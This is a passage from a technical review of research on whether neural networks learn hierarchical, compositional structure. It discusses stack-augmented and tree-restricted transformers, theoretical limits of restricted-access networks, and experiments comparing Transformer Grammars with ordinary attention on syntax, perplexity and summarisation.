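DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, tried to get networks to learn the hierarchical rule without correct trees, large-scale pretraining or very long training. They replaced ordinary attention in one or two layers of a five-layer transformer with a stack, which parsers use to keep track of unfinished phrases.

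The simpler of the two stacks blends the results of adding an item, removing one and doing nothing, so that the network can be trained by gradient descent. The other, a *nondeterministic* stack, tracks many possible sequences of these actions at once, so the network does not have to settle on one reading of a sentence early. With either stack, the network learns how to use it from sentences alone.

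The table shows averages over five runs, with standard deviations. All the networks had about 200,000 weights. The second column gives the average probability that a network produces the entire question correctly.

| Transformer | Whole question | First word of question | Main verb, tense task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% ± 1 | 64.5% ± 25 | 8.6% ± 7 |
| One simple stack | 3.9% ± 4 | 32.5% ± 21 | 4.8% ± 3 |
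| Two simple stacks | 16.1% ± 18 | 69.7% ± 8 | 6.1% ± 4 |
| One nondeterministic stack | 31.8% ± 19 | 73.2% ± 15 | 6.2% ± 7 |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19.1% ± 22 | 86.2% ± 17 | 10.1% ± 11 |

The gain on whole questions is large, but results vary so much between runs that the ranking of the stacks is uncertain. On the tense task, no version came close to following the hierarchical rule. An expanded version of the paper reports improvements on further tasks in English and German, but on the original two tasks the stacks were less consistent than McCoy and colleagues' tree network.

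These networks are also not a clear case of learning hierarchy unaided, because they include a stack, which suits nested structure. Their other layers can attend to any earlier word, but the stack makes them more like Pushdown Layers than an ordinary transformer.

### Looking for the tree inside the network

All of these experiments evaluate a network by its output, but a network can give the right output without working out the meaning of each phrase and then combining the results. The localism test of Hupkes and colleagues checks for this by comparing a network's answers to the same problem solved in two ways. The network first solves the whole problem, such as 14 − (2 + 3). It then solves the parts separately, first 2 + 3 and then 14 minus whatever it answered. A network that computes phrase by phrase should give the same final answer both ways, even if that answer is wrong.

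If replacing a part of the input with its value changes the network's output, that is good evidence that the network does something other than combine the values of the parts. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that it does combine them, because a network that solves both versions correctly will pass the test whatever method it uses. The test also works only when a part's value can be put back into the input, which is possible in arithmetic but not in most sentences.

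Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, measure the network's vectors directly. For every span p of a sentence S, they compute the sum of its word vectors twice, once normally and once with attention to the rest of the sentence blocked. The difference between the two results is

SCI(S, p) = 1 − cos(v_p, ṽ_p)

where v_p is the normal vector, ṽ_p is the one computed in isolation, and the cosine is 1 if they point the same way. A value near 0 means that context hardly affects the span. Each possible tree over the sentence gets the sum of the values for its spans. The *tree projection* is the tree with the lowest total, which the researchers approximate with a chart like the one in Grounded Latent Trees. The network's tree score is the average total over all trees minus the lowest.

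"Red apples rot", for example, has two possible trees, one that groups "red apples" and one that groups "apples rot". Suppose the values of these spans are 0.1 and 0.5. The trees share all their other spans, so the first tree is best, and the score is (0.1 + 0.5)/2 − 0.1 = 0.2. A network whose vectors did not depend on context would score 0, because all trees would be equally good. The score therefore measures whether some spans depend less on their surroundings than others, and does not directly measure restricted access.

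They applied this to eight transformer encoders trained on COGS, GeoQuery and a set of nested instructions on lists. Seven became more tree-like during training. On COGS and the list instructions, the trees also moved closer to the correct ones. When they trained encoders to fill in missing words instead, only two of five became more tree-like and none came to match the correct trees. This fits Ahuja and colleagues' finding that the training objective matters.

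The agreement with correct trees is somewhat inflated, because the researchers let the lower layers see the whole sentence and chose the starting layer for the blocking that gave the best match. In a separate check of how the encoders use context, they found that in six of the eight, changing a word inside a phrase altered the vectors of the other words in that phrase more than changing an equally distant word outside it. With random trees, there was little difference.

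In the later grokking experiments, Murty and colleagues found the highest tree scores at the depths where most runs learned the hierarchical rule. But the networks that failed also had projections close to the correct trees, so a network can group words correctly and still apply the wrong rule.

Sentences generated by a known tree-shaped process allow a stricter comparison, because the best possible way of interpreting them is also known. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024), ordinary transformer encoders came close to this exact method. They learned links between nearby symbols first, then links over longer distances, one level of the hierarchy at a time. So an unrestricted network can learn a hierarchical computation when hierarchy fully determines the data.

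Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, also used sequences from a recursive grammar and asked which layers process the hierarchy. Liu scored each layer by how strongly its attention differed between symbols with different roles in the tree. When the test sequences combined familiar rules with unfamiliar symbol frequencies, the first layer scored highest in models that read from left to right, and the last layer scored highest in models that see the whole sequence. Both scored 0.51.

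The matching scores measure attention patterns rather than accuracy, so they do not support Liu's interpretation that the two kinds of model perform equally well. The evidence linking specialisation to generalisation is that specialisation changed during the same phases of training in which new abilities appeared. In the left-to-right models, however, average specialisation fell slightly as generalisation to new sequences improved. Removing the specialised layers, or replacing their vectors as Liang and colleagues did with looped transformers, would test whether the models depend on those layers.

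### From grammatical preference to new questions

Following the main-clause rule is also less demanding than computing the answer to a new combination. The question task mostly consists of choosing one of two words and copying the rest, whereas evaluating 2 + 3 × 4 requires computing 3 × 4 and using the result in the next step. In DuSell and Cotterell's experiment, the ordinary transformer began 64.5% of the new questions with the right auxiliary but had a 0.5% chance of producing the entire question.

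After fine-tuning on ambiguous data, BART follows the main-clause rule for auxiliaries, but it failed almost completely on the structural tests in COGS. Whatever it learned about auxiliaries in pretraining did not extend to working out the meaning of new sentence structures.

Large language models also do not typically learn from ambiguous data. Their billions of training sentences include many questions that rule out the first-auxiliary rule, so forming such questions correctly is little evidence of a built-in preference for hierarchical rules. That preference matters when the training data fit more than one rule, as CLEVR's do for the question structures in CLOSURE.

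Tree projections provide the closest thing to a direct link between hierarchical computation and generalisation to new combinations. Murty and colleagues saved copies of four-layer encoders throughout training on COGS and GeoQuery and measured their accuracy on the compositional splits. The tree score predicted compositional accuracy better than accuracy on familiar sentences did. However, the copies came from different stages of the same runs, and on COGS both the tree score and compositional accuracy tended to rise during training, so part of the correlation may reflect only training time.

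## What a network with restricted access cannot compute

A network with restricted access computes the vector for a phrase before any other part of the sentence can affect it. This makes some functions awkward to compute and may make others impossible. How much expressivity the network loses depends on how it combines phrases and how much information each phrase's vector can hold.

### How strongly one word can sway the output

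Ram and colleagues divide a sequence-processing network into four components. An encoder turns each word into a vector, a graph specifies which vectors feed into which, a function g combines the vectors that meet at each node, and a function h turns the final vector into an output. In a tree network the graph is a tree, while in a transformer it connects every position in one layer to every position in the next.

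The *locus of influence* of a word measures how strongly it can sway the output. Suppose that when one input of g changes by some amount, the result changes by at most c times that amount. This smoothness constant c is larger for functions that react more sharply. A change in a word that passes through three steps can then grow by a factor of up to c³. A word may also reach the output along several paths, and their effects add up, so the influence of word i is

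δᵢ = Σ c^|P|, over all paths P from word i to the output

where |P| is the number of steps in a path.

In 2 + 3 × 4, for example, a tree could join "2" with "+" and "3" with "×", then "3 ×" with "4", and then the two halves. The symbols 2, + and 4 are two steps from the top, so if c is 2, each has an influence of 4. The 3 and the × are three steps from the top, so each has an influence of 8. The total is 28, so the 2 has a share of 1/7 and the 3 a share of 2/7. Ram and colleagues define a function's *compositional complexity* by the largest influence of any word (δ), the largest share (β) and the shape of the graph.

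With 8 words and c = 2, a balanced tree has one path of three steps from each word, so its bound is 2³ = 8. For a transformer with M layers and L words, Ram and colleagues give a bound of (Lc)^(M+1), which for two layers is 16³ = 4,096. Each word has a share of 1/8 in both networks, so the gap comes entirely from the number of paths. However, this formula overstates the transformer's influence. A word can pass through any of 8 positions in each layer, which makes 64 paths of three steps and an influence of 64 × 2³ = 512, still 64 times the tree's bound.

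Both figures are worst cases. They count a path in full even if the attention weight along it is close to zero, and they assume that one step in a transformer is as smooth as one step in a tree network. The figure of 8 also assumes that the network uses a single tree. In the chart of Grounded Latent Trees, every cell feeds into many longer spans, so a word has many paths to the top. The network behaves like a single tree only when nearly all the probability falls on one split of each span.

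### Fixed structures and varying ones

Arithmetic needs different trees for different inputs, since 2 + 3 × 4 requires joining 3 and 4 first and 2 × 3 + 4 requires joining 2 and 3. Ram and colleagues prove a theorem about approximating such a function with a network whose graph is the same for every input of a given length. Under the paper's assumptions, even the best such network has a worst-case error within these limits:

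C₁ δ ≤ error ≤ C₂ δ / β

For functions that follow balanced trees over 8 words, with δ = 8 and β = 1/8, the worst-case error lies between 8C₁ and 64C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The lower limit means that no choice of g and h removes the error. Functions in which single words have little influence are easier to approximate with a fixed graph.

The theorem is an argument against fixed trees, but not against restricted access in general. It applies to networks that always use a balanced or right-branching tree, like some of those that Shi and colleagues tested, but not to Grounded Latent Trees, whose split probabilities depend on the input. A standard transformer's graph is also fixed, because its attention weights are never exactly zero. The graph would vary with the input only if each position attended to a few others, chosen by their scores, and ignored the rest.

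The theorem does not rule out a transformer imitating a tree, because it compares functions with the same limits on influence, and a transformer allows far more influence than the tree does. The lower limit also rests on strong assumptions. One is that changing the most influential word alters the output in proportion to δ. Another is that changing many words alters the output at least as much as changing that one word, although in general the effects of several changes can cancel out.

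A further theorem by Ram and colleagues bounds how much worse a trained network does on new combinations than on its training data. Every input contains two parts that the correct tree processes separately before joining them. Each part in a test input also occurred in training, but not necessarily with the same partner. With 100 possible first parts and 100 possible second parts, a few hundred well-chosen examples can cover all the parts, compared with 10,000 combinations. The bound is

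gap ≤ C_N γδ + (2N C_N γδ + 1) √(2 ln(2/ξ) / N)

where N is the number of training examples, γ is the smoothness constant of h, C_N is a quantity that depends on N, and ξ sets how likely the bound is to fail. The guarantee becomes tighter as δ falls. Suppose that γ is 1 and C_N is 1/N. For 8 words, the factor in front of the square root is then 2 × 8 + 1 = 17 for a balanced tree. A recurrent network that reads from left to right has a chain as its graph, with up to seven steps from a word to the output, so its δ is 2⁷ = 128 and the factor is 257. To get the same guarantee, the chain needs about (257/17)² ≈ 230 times as many examples.

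The theorem assumes that the learner receives the correct word encoder and the correct tree for every input, so it learns only how to combine vectors and read off the answer. In practice, much of the difficulty is finding the tree, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also requires every phrase to feed into exactly one larger phrase. This excludes transformers, so the theorem cannot show that they generalise worse. A loose upper bound on the gap also does not prove that the gap is large.

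### When the last word decides the structure of the first

A parser that does not see enough of a sentence sometimes cannot find its syntax tree. "I drink coffee with milk" and "I drink coffee with friends" are identical until the last word, but "coffee with milk" is a phrase and "coffee with friends" is not. *The Limitations of Limited Context for Constituency Parsing* (Li and Risteski, 2021) uses this kind of example to prove the limitation formally.

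They studied two kinds of parser. A *distance-based* parser assigns a number to each gap between neighbouring words, cuts the sentence at the largest number, and repeats this inside each piece. The ON-LSTM builds its trees this way. A *transition-based* parser reads the words in order and decides at each word which phrases to open or close. In practice, both usually make these decisions from the words read so far or from a limited window.

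The proof uses a family of grammars in which every sentence begins with the same words. In one of the smallest grammars, each sentence consists of a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄, then a filler word a₅, then one of three equally likely final words. The final word determines how the first four words divide.

| Final word | Structure of the first four words |
|---|---|
| c₁ | (a₁) (a₂ a₃ a₄) |
| c₂ | (a₁ a₂) (a₃ a₄) |
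| c₃ | (a₁ a₂ a₃) (a₄) |

A parser that looks one word ahead has seen nothing past a₅ when it finishes with a₄. It has the same information in all three sentences, so it must divide the first four words the same way each time and is right for at most one of the three. With 100 final words instead of three, and correspondingly more words at the start, it is right at most 1% of the time. For any fixed look-ahead, enough filler words will keep the final word out of view. A parser that reads right to left has the same problem with the mirror image of this grammar.

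A distance-based parser that sees the whole sentence can represent the most probable tree for every sentence of any such grammar. It gives the largest number to the gap where the tree first divides and successively smaller numbers to the divisions below it. The failure therefore comes from the limited view, not from the use of distances. Li and Risteski add that one difficult grammar does not prove that the same parsers will fail on real text, although the example of "milk" and "friends" suggests that the difficulty occurs there too. Their theorems cover what a parser can represent, not whether training would find a good one.

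### One vector for every reading of a span

Li and Risteski's proofs do not cover bottom-up charts, where each cell is computed from all of its span and nothing outside it, so we can only infer how far their result applies to such charts.

In their grammar, Grounded Latent Trees computes the same cell for a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄, with the same split probabilities, in all three sentences. Taking the most probable split in each cell therefore gives these words the same structure in all three, so the model has the same weakness as the left-to-right parser when used to recover the tree. It may still give the right answer, because the cell for the whole sentence includes the final word and can use it to interpret the contents of the smaller cell.

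In the classical CKY algorithm, each cell holds a score for every grammatical category that the span could belong to, rather than a vector. In Li and Risteski's grammar, the cell for the first four words holds three entries, A₁, A₂ and A₃, each with its own way of dividing the words. The cell for the filler and the final word holds one entry, such as B₂ if the final word is c₂. The grammar's top rules join A₁ only with B₁, A₂ only with B₂ and A₃ only with B₃, so the final word determines which A entry is correct. Classical CKY has access to no more of the sentence than Grounded Latent Trees does, and it parses all three sentences correctly.

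Classical CKY keeps competing analyses apart, while Grounded Latent Trees averages them into one vector. This averaging, rather than restricted access, can rule out the correct parse here because it can lose information. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (½, ½), but so do (1, 1) and (0, 0), and no later step can recover which pair produced the average. The composition function could learn to avoid this by storing different analyses in different parts of the vector, but the vector has a fixed length, while the number of analyses can grow with the length of the span. A ten-word span has 4,862 possible binary trees.

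A network could also postpone the decision by passing the words themselves upwards and working out the structure once the final word is available. It would then need a powerful function for joining phrases, which Bogin and colleagues avoided because such a function can learn shortcuts. Using one would remove much of the protection against shortcuts, while a weaker function would require the vectors to hold every analysis that might still turn out to be right.

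There is some evidence that averaging causes errors in practice. Bogin and colleagues examined 25 of their model's mistakes on CLOSURE and traced nine to uncertainty about the tree. In these cases, the model spread its probability over more than one split, and the mixture led to a wrong answer. For "same color as the cube", it gave similar probabilities to the split after "same" and the split after "color". Four of the nine errors involved questions that were themselves ambiguous, so only about five are clear cases.

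### Words whose meaning lies elsewhere

Structure is not the only thing that can depend on distant words. Pronouns do too, which is why Bogin and colleagues made an exception to restricted access for them. In "there is a red sphere; what is its material?", each word after the semicolon gets a mixture of the set of objects that the first sentence refers to and the set it would have on its own:

d = r₁ d_first + r₂ d_own

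The model computes the weights r₁ and r₂, which add up to 1, from the word's own vector, so it can learn that "its" should take almost everything from the first sentence and "material" almost nothing. This works only if the pronoun refers to the same thing as the first sentence as a whole. In "there is a red sphere left of a cube; what is its material?", the rule cannot make "its" refer to the cube.

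Ambiguous words raise the same difficulty without a signal like "its". *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* (Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes, 2021) gives the example "She hated bananas and she liked dates", where "bananas" shows which meaning of "dates" is intended. A network that works phrase by phrase has to carry both meanings through "liked dates" and "she liked dates", and can choose between them only when it combines the two halves of the sentence.

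A network with restricted access can still give an idiom such as "raining cats and dogs" a special meaning because all its words lie within one span, though a weak joining step may not detect the combination. When a phrase can be literal or idiomatic, the network also needs context, as in "the child kicked the bucket off the pavement". The network computes a vector for "kicked the bucket" before it reaches "off the pavement", so that vector must still allow both readings.

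To find out how much context real language needs, Dankers and colleagues trained transformers to translate from English to Dutch on 1 million, about 9 million or 69 million sentence pairs. They made small changes to a sentence and checked whether the translation of the rest stayed the same. For example, they joined two sentences with "and", changed a noun in the first, and compared the translations of the second. A strictly local translator would pass this test every time. The transformers often translated the unchanged sentence differently, though less often when trained on more data.

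Some of these changes might have been justified, so the researchers examined 900 pairs of inconsistent translations by hand. In the tests that replaced a noun or a neighbouring sentence, 40% of the changes involved an error in one of the two translations, 38% were harmless rephrasings, 16% reflected an ambiguity in the English, and 6% were differences in formatting. In the tests that replaced a word with a synonym, only 24% of the changes concerned the synonym itself. In "the king that eats the doughnut", one model occasionally translated "doughnut" or "donut" as "ezel", the Dutch for "donkey".

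The 40% supports the case for restricted access, because those errors came with changes that should not have mattered. The 16% shows that the input often left more than one meaning open, but the analysis found no sign that the transformers were using context to choose well between them. It also found no reasons for their choices in the altered words, such as a change of tone between British and American spellings.

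The same transformers sometimes translated too locally. Dankers and colleagues tested 20 idioms whose correct Dutch translation differs from the literal one, such as "by heart", which becomes "uit het hoofd" ("from the head"). Early in training, the models produced only common Dutch words. They then translated the idioms literally, using "hart" ("heart"), before learning the idiomatic versions. At the end of training, models trained on less data still translated literally more often. When the researchers surrounded an idiom with ten random words, even the trained models translated nearly all of the idioms literally, so they had been relying on context to recognise them.

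These models were small by today's standards, and current translators are far better, but the experiment's finding about language does not depend on the model. A translator has to treat most phrases the same way wherever they occur and also notice the few cases where the surroundings matter. Restricted access guarantees the consistent treatment but makes the exceptions harder to notice.

### Questions that do not match their phrases

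Bogin and colleagues identify a more basic obstacle. To answer "What is the most common shape?", a model has to group the objects by shape, count each group and pick the largest. They argue that a model cannot build this reasoning from the spans of the question, because the words "most common" stand for several operations at once and the question mentions none of the groups.

That conclusion is too strong for restricted access in general. A span can refer to an operation instead of a set of objects. In arithmetic, the ideal vector for "2 +" means "add 2 to what follows", and "most common" could likewise mean "group the objects by what follows, count them and take the largest group". A network could then combine "most common" with "shape" without looking outside the span. Grounded Latent Trees cannot do this with its denotations, because each is a set of objects and none of the model's four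 modules counts or groups.

The same limit affects questions such as "is the number of cubes higher than the number of spheres?", in which each half should refer to a number. The model can still use the vector for the whole question, but then its trees no longer explain the answer.

In an analysis of 150 questions that people had written about CLEVR images, the model correctly answered 71 of the 80 that used only concepts from its original training data, sometimes in a new phrasing. It also learned some new concepts, with 10 of 12 right on questions with "all" and 8 of 10 on superlatives such as "furthest". But it got only one of four questions that required counting abstract things, such as the different shapes in an image. Four questions are too few to estimate a success rate, although the result is what one would expect of a model whose phrases can refer only to objects.

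### How much a phrase has to carry

A network with restricted access can handle many dependencies on context if its vectors have enough capacity to store partial results. Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, tested this by varying how much information tree LSTMs could pass up the tree. The networks received the correct tree for each input.

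The task was to evaluate expressions with plus signs, minus signs and brackets. The numeral 0 meant zero in the left half of an expression, but in the right half it stood for the first number in the whole expression. In (5 − 2) + (0 − 1), for example, the 0 means 5, so the answer is 3 + 4 = 7 instead of 2. The span "0 − 1" alone does not show that the first number is 5 or that the span is in the right half. About 12% of the training expressions contained such exceptions.

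A network that passes up only the value of each phrase cannot get these right. The tree LSTMs with full-sized vectors came close to the correct answers. They followed the tree exactly, but their vectors also passed up information about individual numbers. Tree-shaped computation therefore does not guarantee strict localism.

The dependency takes little room in this case. For each phrase, the network needs to pass on three numbers: the phrase's value with every 0 counted as zero, how many times to add the unknown first number, and the phrase's own first number. For (5 − 2), these are 3, 0 and 5. For (0 − 1), they are −1, 1 and 0. At the top, the network adds 3, −1 and one copy of the 5, which gives 7. Every further kind of dependency on context adds to the list, so the room needed depends on how many kinds there are and how compactly the network can store them.

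Dankers and Titov then restricted the vectors in three ways: by penalising the amount of information passed from phrase to phrase, by randomly switching off parts of the vectors during training, and by shortening them from 150 numbers to as few as 25. All three disproportionately harmed the networks' handling of exceptions. With a strong enough penalty, the network never learned the second meaning of 0 and treated it as zero everywhere. All the networks did this early in training, but those with little or no penalty later stopped.

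The researchers used this effect to measure how far the meaning of an example departs from strict composition, by comparing the vectors of a network with a bottleneck to those of one without. They applied the measure to film reviews, where the task was to rate a sentence from very negative to very positive. The bottleneck tended to change the vectors more for sentences that contain sarcasm, idioms or mixed feelings, or in which a phrase reverses the sentiment of its parts, than for sentences whose parts agree.

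They also split the data in two ways, with the most compositional sentences as the test set in one and the least compositional in the other. An ordinary recurrent network scored 50.5% on the most compositional sentences and 39.4% on the least compositional. RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, scored 54.6% and 51.6%. Its smaller drop is consistent with contextualised representations being useful for the least compositional sentences, although RoBERTa had also seen far more text. No one had labelled the sentences by how compositional they were, so the ranking has only indirect support.

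The arithmetic result shows a trade-off for designers of restricted networks. Large vectors make up for part of what the restriction removes, but they do so by letting the network delay decisions. Bahdanau and colleagues found that a wide channel between modules hurt generalisation on CLOSURE, but a narrow channel kept the network from handling the exceptions here.

### What transformers can represent of nested structure

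Transformers also have limits. Merrill and colleagues showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't evaluate every formula built from "and" and "or". A tree network can, because it takes more steps when the formula is deeper. So on problems with deep nesting and no dependence on context, restricted access is no disadvantage and the transformer is the weaker design.

Most sentences are not very deeply nested, so what a transformer can do up to a limited depth is more relevant to language. Hahn (2020) and Yao and colleagues (2021) studied transformers on languages of matching brackets, the simplest kind of nesting. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, consider grammars with many categories and rules, in which every path from the top of the tree to a word has the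 same length d. They prove that for every such grammar in which all the rules for a given category have the same number of parts, some transformer can predict which words may come next at any point in a sentence.

The construction works through the tree one level at a time. Each layer has one attention head for every *tree shape*, a tree without its labels. The head for a given shape collects the parts of a phrase. The next component of the layer then looks up the rule with those parts and records the category of the phrase. The categories from lower levels remain available in other parts of the vector. After d such layers, 5d + 7 layers without attention compute which words could continue the unfinished phrases.

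For a grammar with three levels, two tree shapes, 10 rules per level and at most three parts per rule, the transformer needs 3 layers with attention and 22 without. Each layer without attention has at most 4 × 2 × 3 × 10² = 2,400 neurons. Storing all the sentences would take exponentially many neurons, so the transformer needs far fewer by following the hierarchy.

But the size of the network also grows in proportion to the number of tree shapes, which can rise very quickly with depth. If the top of the tree always has three branches and every other phrase can have two or three, there are 12³ = 1,728 shapes with three levels and about 6.6 billion with four. Nandakumar and colleagues concede that their bound is not tight for real collections of text. The grammars also exclude recursion, in which a phrase can contain another of the same kind without limit, and the attention in the construction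 depends only on the positions of words. The theorem proves that a suitable transformer exists, but training might not find it.

Nandakumar and colleagues set out to explain experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), who trained 12-layer transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on sentences of up to 729 symbols from artificial grammars. The networks learned to generate correct sentences almost perfectly, and a linear decoder could recover which grammatical category covered which span. Classical CKY keeps the same information in its chart, so an unrestricted network can learn to keep separate the categories that Grounded Latent Trees has to merge into one vector per span. The grammars had a fixed depth, so the experiments don't show how such a network handles sentences nested more deeply than any it has seen.

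## What restriction costs in language modelling, speed and range of tasks

A network with restricted access provably cannot compute some functions, but predicting ordinary text might rarely require them. To measure the practical effect of a restriction, researchers train the same transformer with and without it, then compare how well the two versions predict text, how fast they run and how well they perform on tasks their designers did not have in mind.

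### Two scores that can disagree

Perplexity, the measure of a model's uncertainty about text, comes from the probability p(x) that the model gives to each sentence x of a test text with N words:

perplexity = (Π p(x))^(−1/N)

The symbol Π stands for multiplication over all the sentences. If the test text has two words and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4.

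Some models generate a parse tree along with the words, so they give a probability to each pair of sentence and tree. The probability of a sentence is then the sum over all its possible trees. The number of trees is infinite, so researchers usually add up about 300 likely ones supplied by a parser. This underestimates the sentence's probability, so published perplexities for these models are upper bounds. For a sentence of 20 words, the perplexity is 0.5% too high if the missing trees hold 10% of the sentence's probability, and 12% too high if they hold 90%.

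The *syntactic generalisation score* is a model's average result on SyntaxGym, a test of grammar. A model passes an item if its *surprisals* (−log₂ p, where p is the probability it gives a word) satisfy an inequality. For example, "is" should have a lower surprisal than "are" after "The author that hurt the senators". A model that gives "is" a probability of 2% and "are" 1% passes, with surprisals of 5.6 and 6.6 bits, although both probabilities are low. A model can therefore do well on SyntaxGym and still predict text badly.

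### One vector for each finished phrase

Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, used masking to build the tree into a language model. The model writes labelled brackets among the words, so "the blue bird sings" becomes

(S (NP the blue bird NP) (VP sings VP) S)

where S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. Whenever the model closes a phrase, it processes the closing bracket twice. The first time, the bracket can attend only to the parts of its own phrase, and the result is one vector for "the blue bird". The second time, it can attend to everything still available, so that the model can predict what comes next. From then on, the mask hides the three words. When the model reaches "sings", it can attend to the vector for the noun phrase and to the brackets that are still open, but not to "bird".

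Transformer Grammars restrict attention slightly less than Grounded Latent Trees do. At the first layer, "sings" can attend to the noun phrase, so at the second layer the vector for the verb phrase may contain information about the subject. Sartran and colleagues argue that the network gains little from using this route, because later words can attend to the subject directly. The design also needs at least as many layers as the tree has levels for the deepest words to affect the vector for the whole sentence.

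The model was compared with two others of the same size, 252 million weights, trained on the same 40 million words of news text. One processed the same trees with ordinary attention, and the other received only the words. Each figure is an average over 100 training runs.

| Model | Syntactic score | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Grammars | 82.5 | 30.3 | 26.3 |
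| Trees with ordinary attention | 80.2 | 29.8 | 22.1 |
| Words only | 69.5 | 31.2 | 23.1 |

Transformer Grammars scored 13 points higher on syntax than the words-only model. Training on trees added 10.7 of those points, while the mask and the way the model composes phrases added only 2.3. Most of that 2.3-point gain was on tests of *licensing*, where one word is acceptable only if another stands in the right structural position. For example, "himself" needs a suitable noun in such a position.

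The restriction raised perplexity by about 0.5 points on single sentences and by 4.2 points, or 19%, on whole documents. The increase was larger on documents because the rest of the document can use only one vector from each finished sentence. The perplexities of both tree models are upper bounds, so the bound is unlikely to explain a gap this large between them.

### Rare words, repeated words and wrong trees

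To see where the loss came from, Sartran and colleagues took the difference between the two tree models' log probabilities for each word of a set of documents:

Δ = log p(word | Transformer Grammars) − log p(word | trees with ordinary attention)

They then used regression to relate Δ to the word's frequency in the training text. Δ averaged −0.05 for words that made up at least one in a thousand of the training words, −0.24 for less common ones and −0.55 for words rarer than one in a hundred thousand. With natural logarithms, −0.55 means the masked model typically gave these rarest words a probability about 42% lower.

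In a second regression, the masked model's probability was typically 25% lower for words that had appeared in an earlier sentence but not in the current one. It was 10% lower for words already used in the current sentence and 13% lower for words new to the document. This pattern makes sense. If a news story mentions an unusual surname in its first sentence, a model with ordinary attention can look back and copy it, but the masked model can do so only if its vector for that sentence has kept the name. Sartran and colleagues found independent signs that the vectors often lose such words, since small classifiers had more trouble identifying the words in a phrase from the masked model's vectors than from those of the other models.

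The regressions explain only 4% and 1% of the variation in Δ, so they describe average tendencies but not most word-by-word differences. They also don't show how much of the 19% would disappear if the model could copy.

Another experiment replaced the correct trees with wrong ones while keeping the words in order. Left-branching and right-branching trees join the words one at a time from one end, and reversed trees put the parts of each phrase in the opposite order. The scores below come from development data, so they differ slightly from those above.

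| Trees in training | Mask: syntactic score | Mask: document perplexity | Ordinary attention: syntactic score | Ordinary attention: document perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82.5 | 26.9 | 80.2 | 22.3 |
| Left-branching | 57.2 | 41.3 | 64.3 | 25.2 |
| Right-branching | 52.1 | 29.2 | 53.4 | 24.4 |
| Reversed | 53.9 | 43.7 | 57.3 | 28.3 |

The words-only model had a syntactic score of 69.5 and a document perplexity of 23.3, so wrong trees were worse than none for both designs. Shi and colleagues had found that trivial trees did no harm on classification and translation tasks, but a model that has to predict every word and bracket is more sensitive. Wrong trees did much more damage to perplexity with the mask, because the brackets then determine which words remain visible, whereas a model with ordinary attention can learn to ignore a useless bracket. Masking by phrase therefore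 depends heavily on the quality of the trees.

### Sixteen designs

Transformer Grammars differ from the unmasked tree model in two ways at once: they compose each phrase into a vector, and they hide its words afterwards. For *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025), researchers separated the two by training sixteen models that combine four choices:

- The trees are binary, so that every phrase has two parts, or they allow any number of parts.
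- The model marks both ends of a phrase or only its end.
- The transformer itself composes the phrase vector, or a small separate network does.
- The words of a finished phrase are hidden or stay visible.

All the models were about the size of GPT-2 small and were trained on the news collection that Sartran and colleagues used. The table shows two pairs of models that differ only in whether words are hidden, and two baselines without composition. The last column is the average of three measures of overlap with human summaries on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

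| Model | Syntactic score | Document perplexity | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 64.1 | 17.31 | 18.82 |
| Trees, no composition | 73.1 | 19.97 | 20.88 |
| Binary trees, separate composition, words visible | 80.1 | 20.51 | 20.33 |
| The same, words hidden | 82.4 | 24.15 | 16.02 |
| Non-binary trees, composition by the transformer, words visible | 78.1 | 18.11 | 20.81 |
| The same, words hidden | 75.6 | 22.30 | 18.07 |

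The model in the last row is essentially Transformer Grammars without phrase labels. It beat the model without composition by 2.5 points on syntax, close to the 2.3 points that Sartran and colleagues found. But the version that composes phrases and leaves the words visible did even better. For trees of this kind, the gain on syntax apparently came from composing phrases, and hiding the words reduced it.

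With binary trees, hiding the words raised the syntactic score in all four pairs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. With non-binary trees, it lowered the score by 2.5 and 6.2 points when the transformer composed the phrases. When the small separate network composed them, scores were between 41 and 52 with or without hiding, below even the words-only model's score. The researchers think that this network was too small to handle phrases with varying numbers of parts, and that hiding words helps grammar only when the composition works well. This is plausible because a poor phrase vector does the most harm when it is the only record of the phrase.

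Hiding the words worsened prediction in all eight pairs, raising perplexity by between 0.2 and 4.5 points. All four masked models tested on summarisation scored below the words-only model, while their four counterparts with visible words scored above it. The tree models also received parse trees of the articles, which the words-only model did not, so the masked models did worse despite having more information. In a test on everyday dialogue, all four masked models again scored below the words-only model.

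Comparisons between the tree models and the words-only model are less certain because the tree models' perplexities are upper bounds. For the model without composition, perplexity was 20.99 with a single tree per sentence and 19.97 with 300. Adding more trees would probably lower it further, but by less than that. The bound is also loose because the researchers kept only the most probable tree for every earlier sentence in a document. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between 17.31 and 19.97 is real.

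### Larger models and more text

*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with models of up to 1 billion weights. At 500 million weights, it compared the mask of Transformer Grammars with ordinary attention on the same sequences of words and brackets. The training text was about 800 million tokens of BBC news. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair.

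| Model, 500 million weights | Syntactic score | BLiMP | Document perplexity | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 80.9 | 72.3 | 14.0 | 23.1 |
| Trees, ordinary attention | 80.7 | 83.7 | 13.9 | 23.6 |
| Trees, full mask | 79.6 | 83.3 | 15.5 | 20.7 |
| Trees, mask on half the attention heads | 79.8 | 83.4 | 13.8 | 23.3 |

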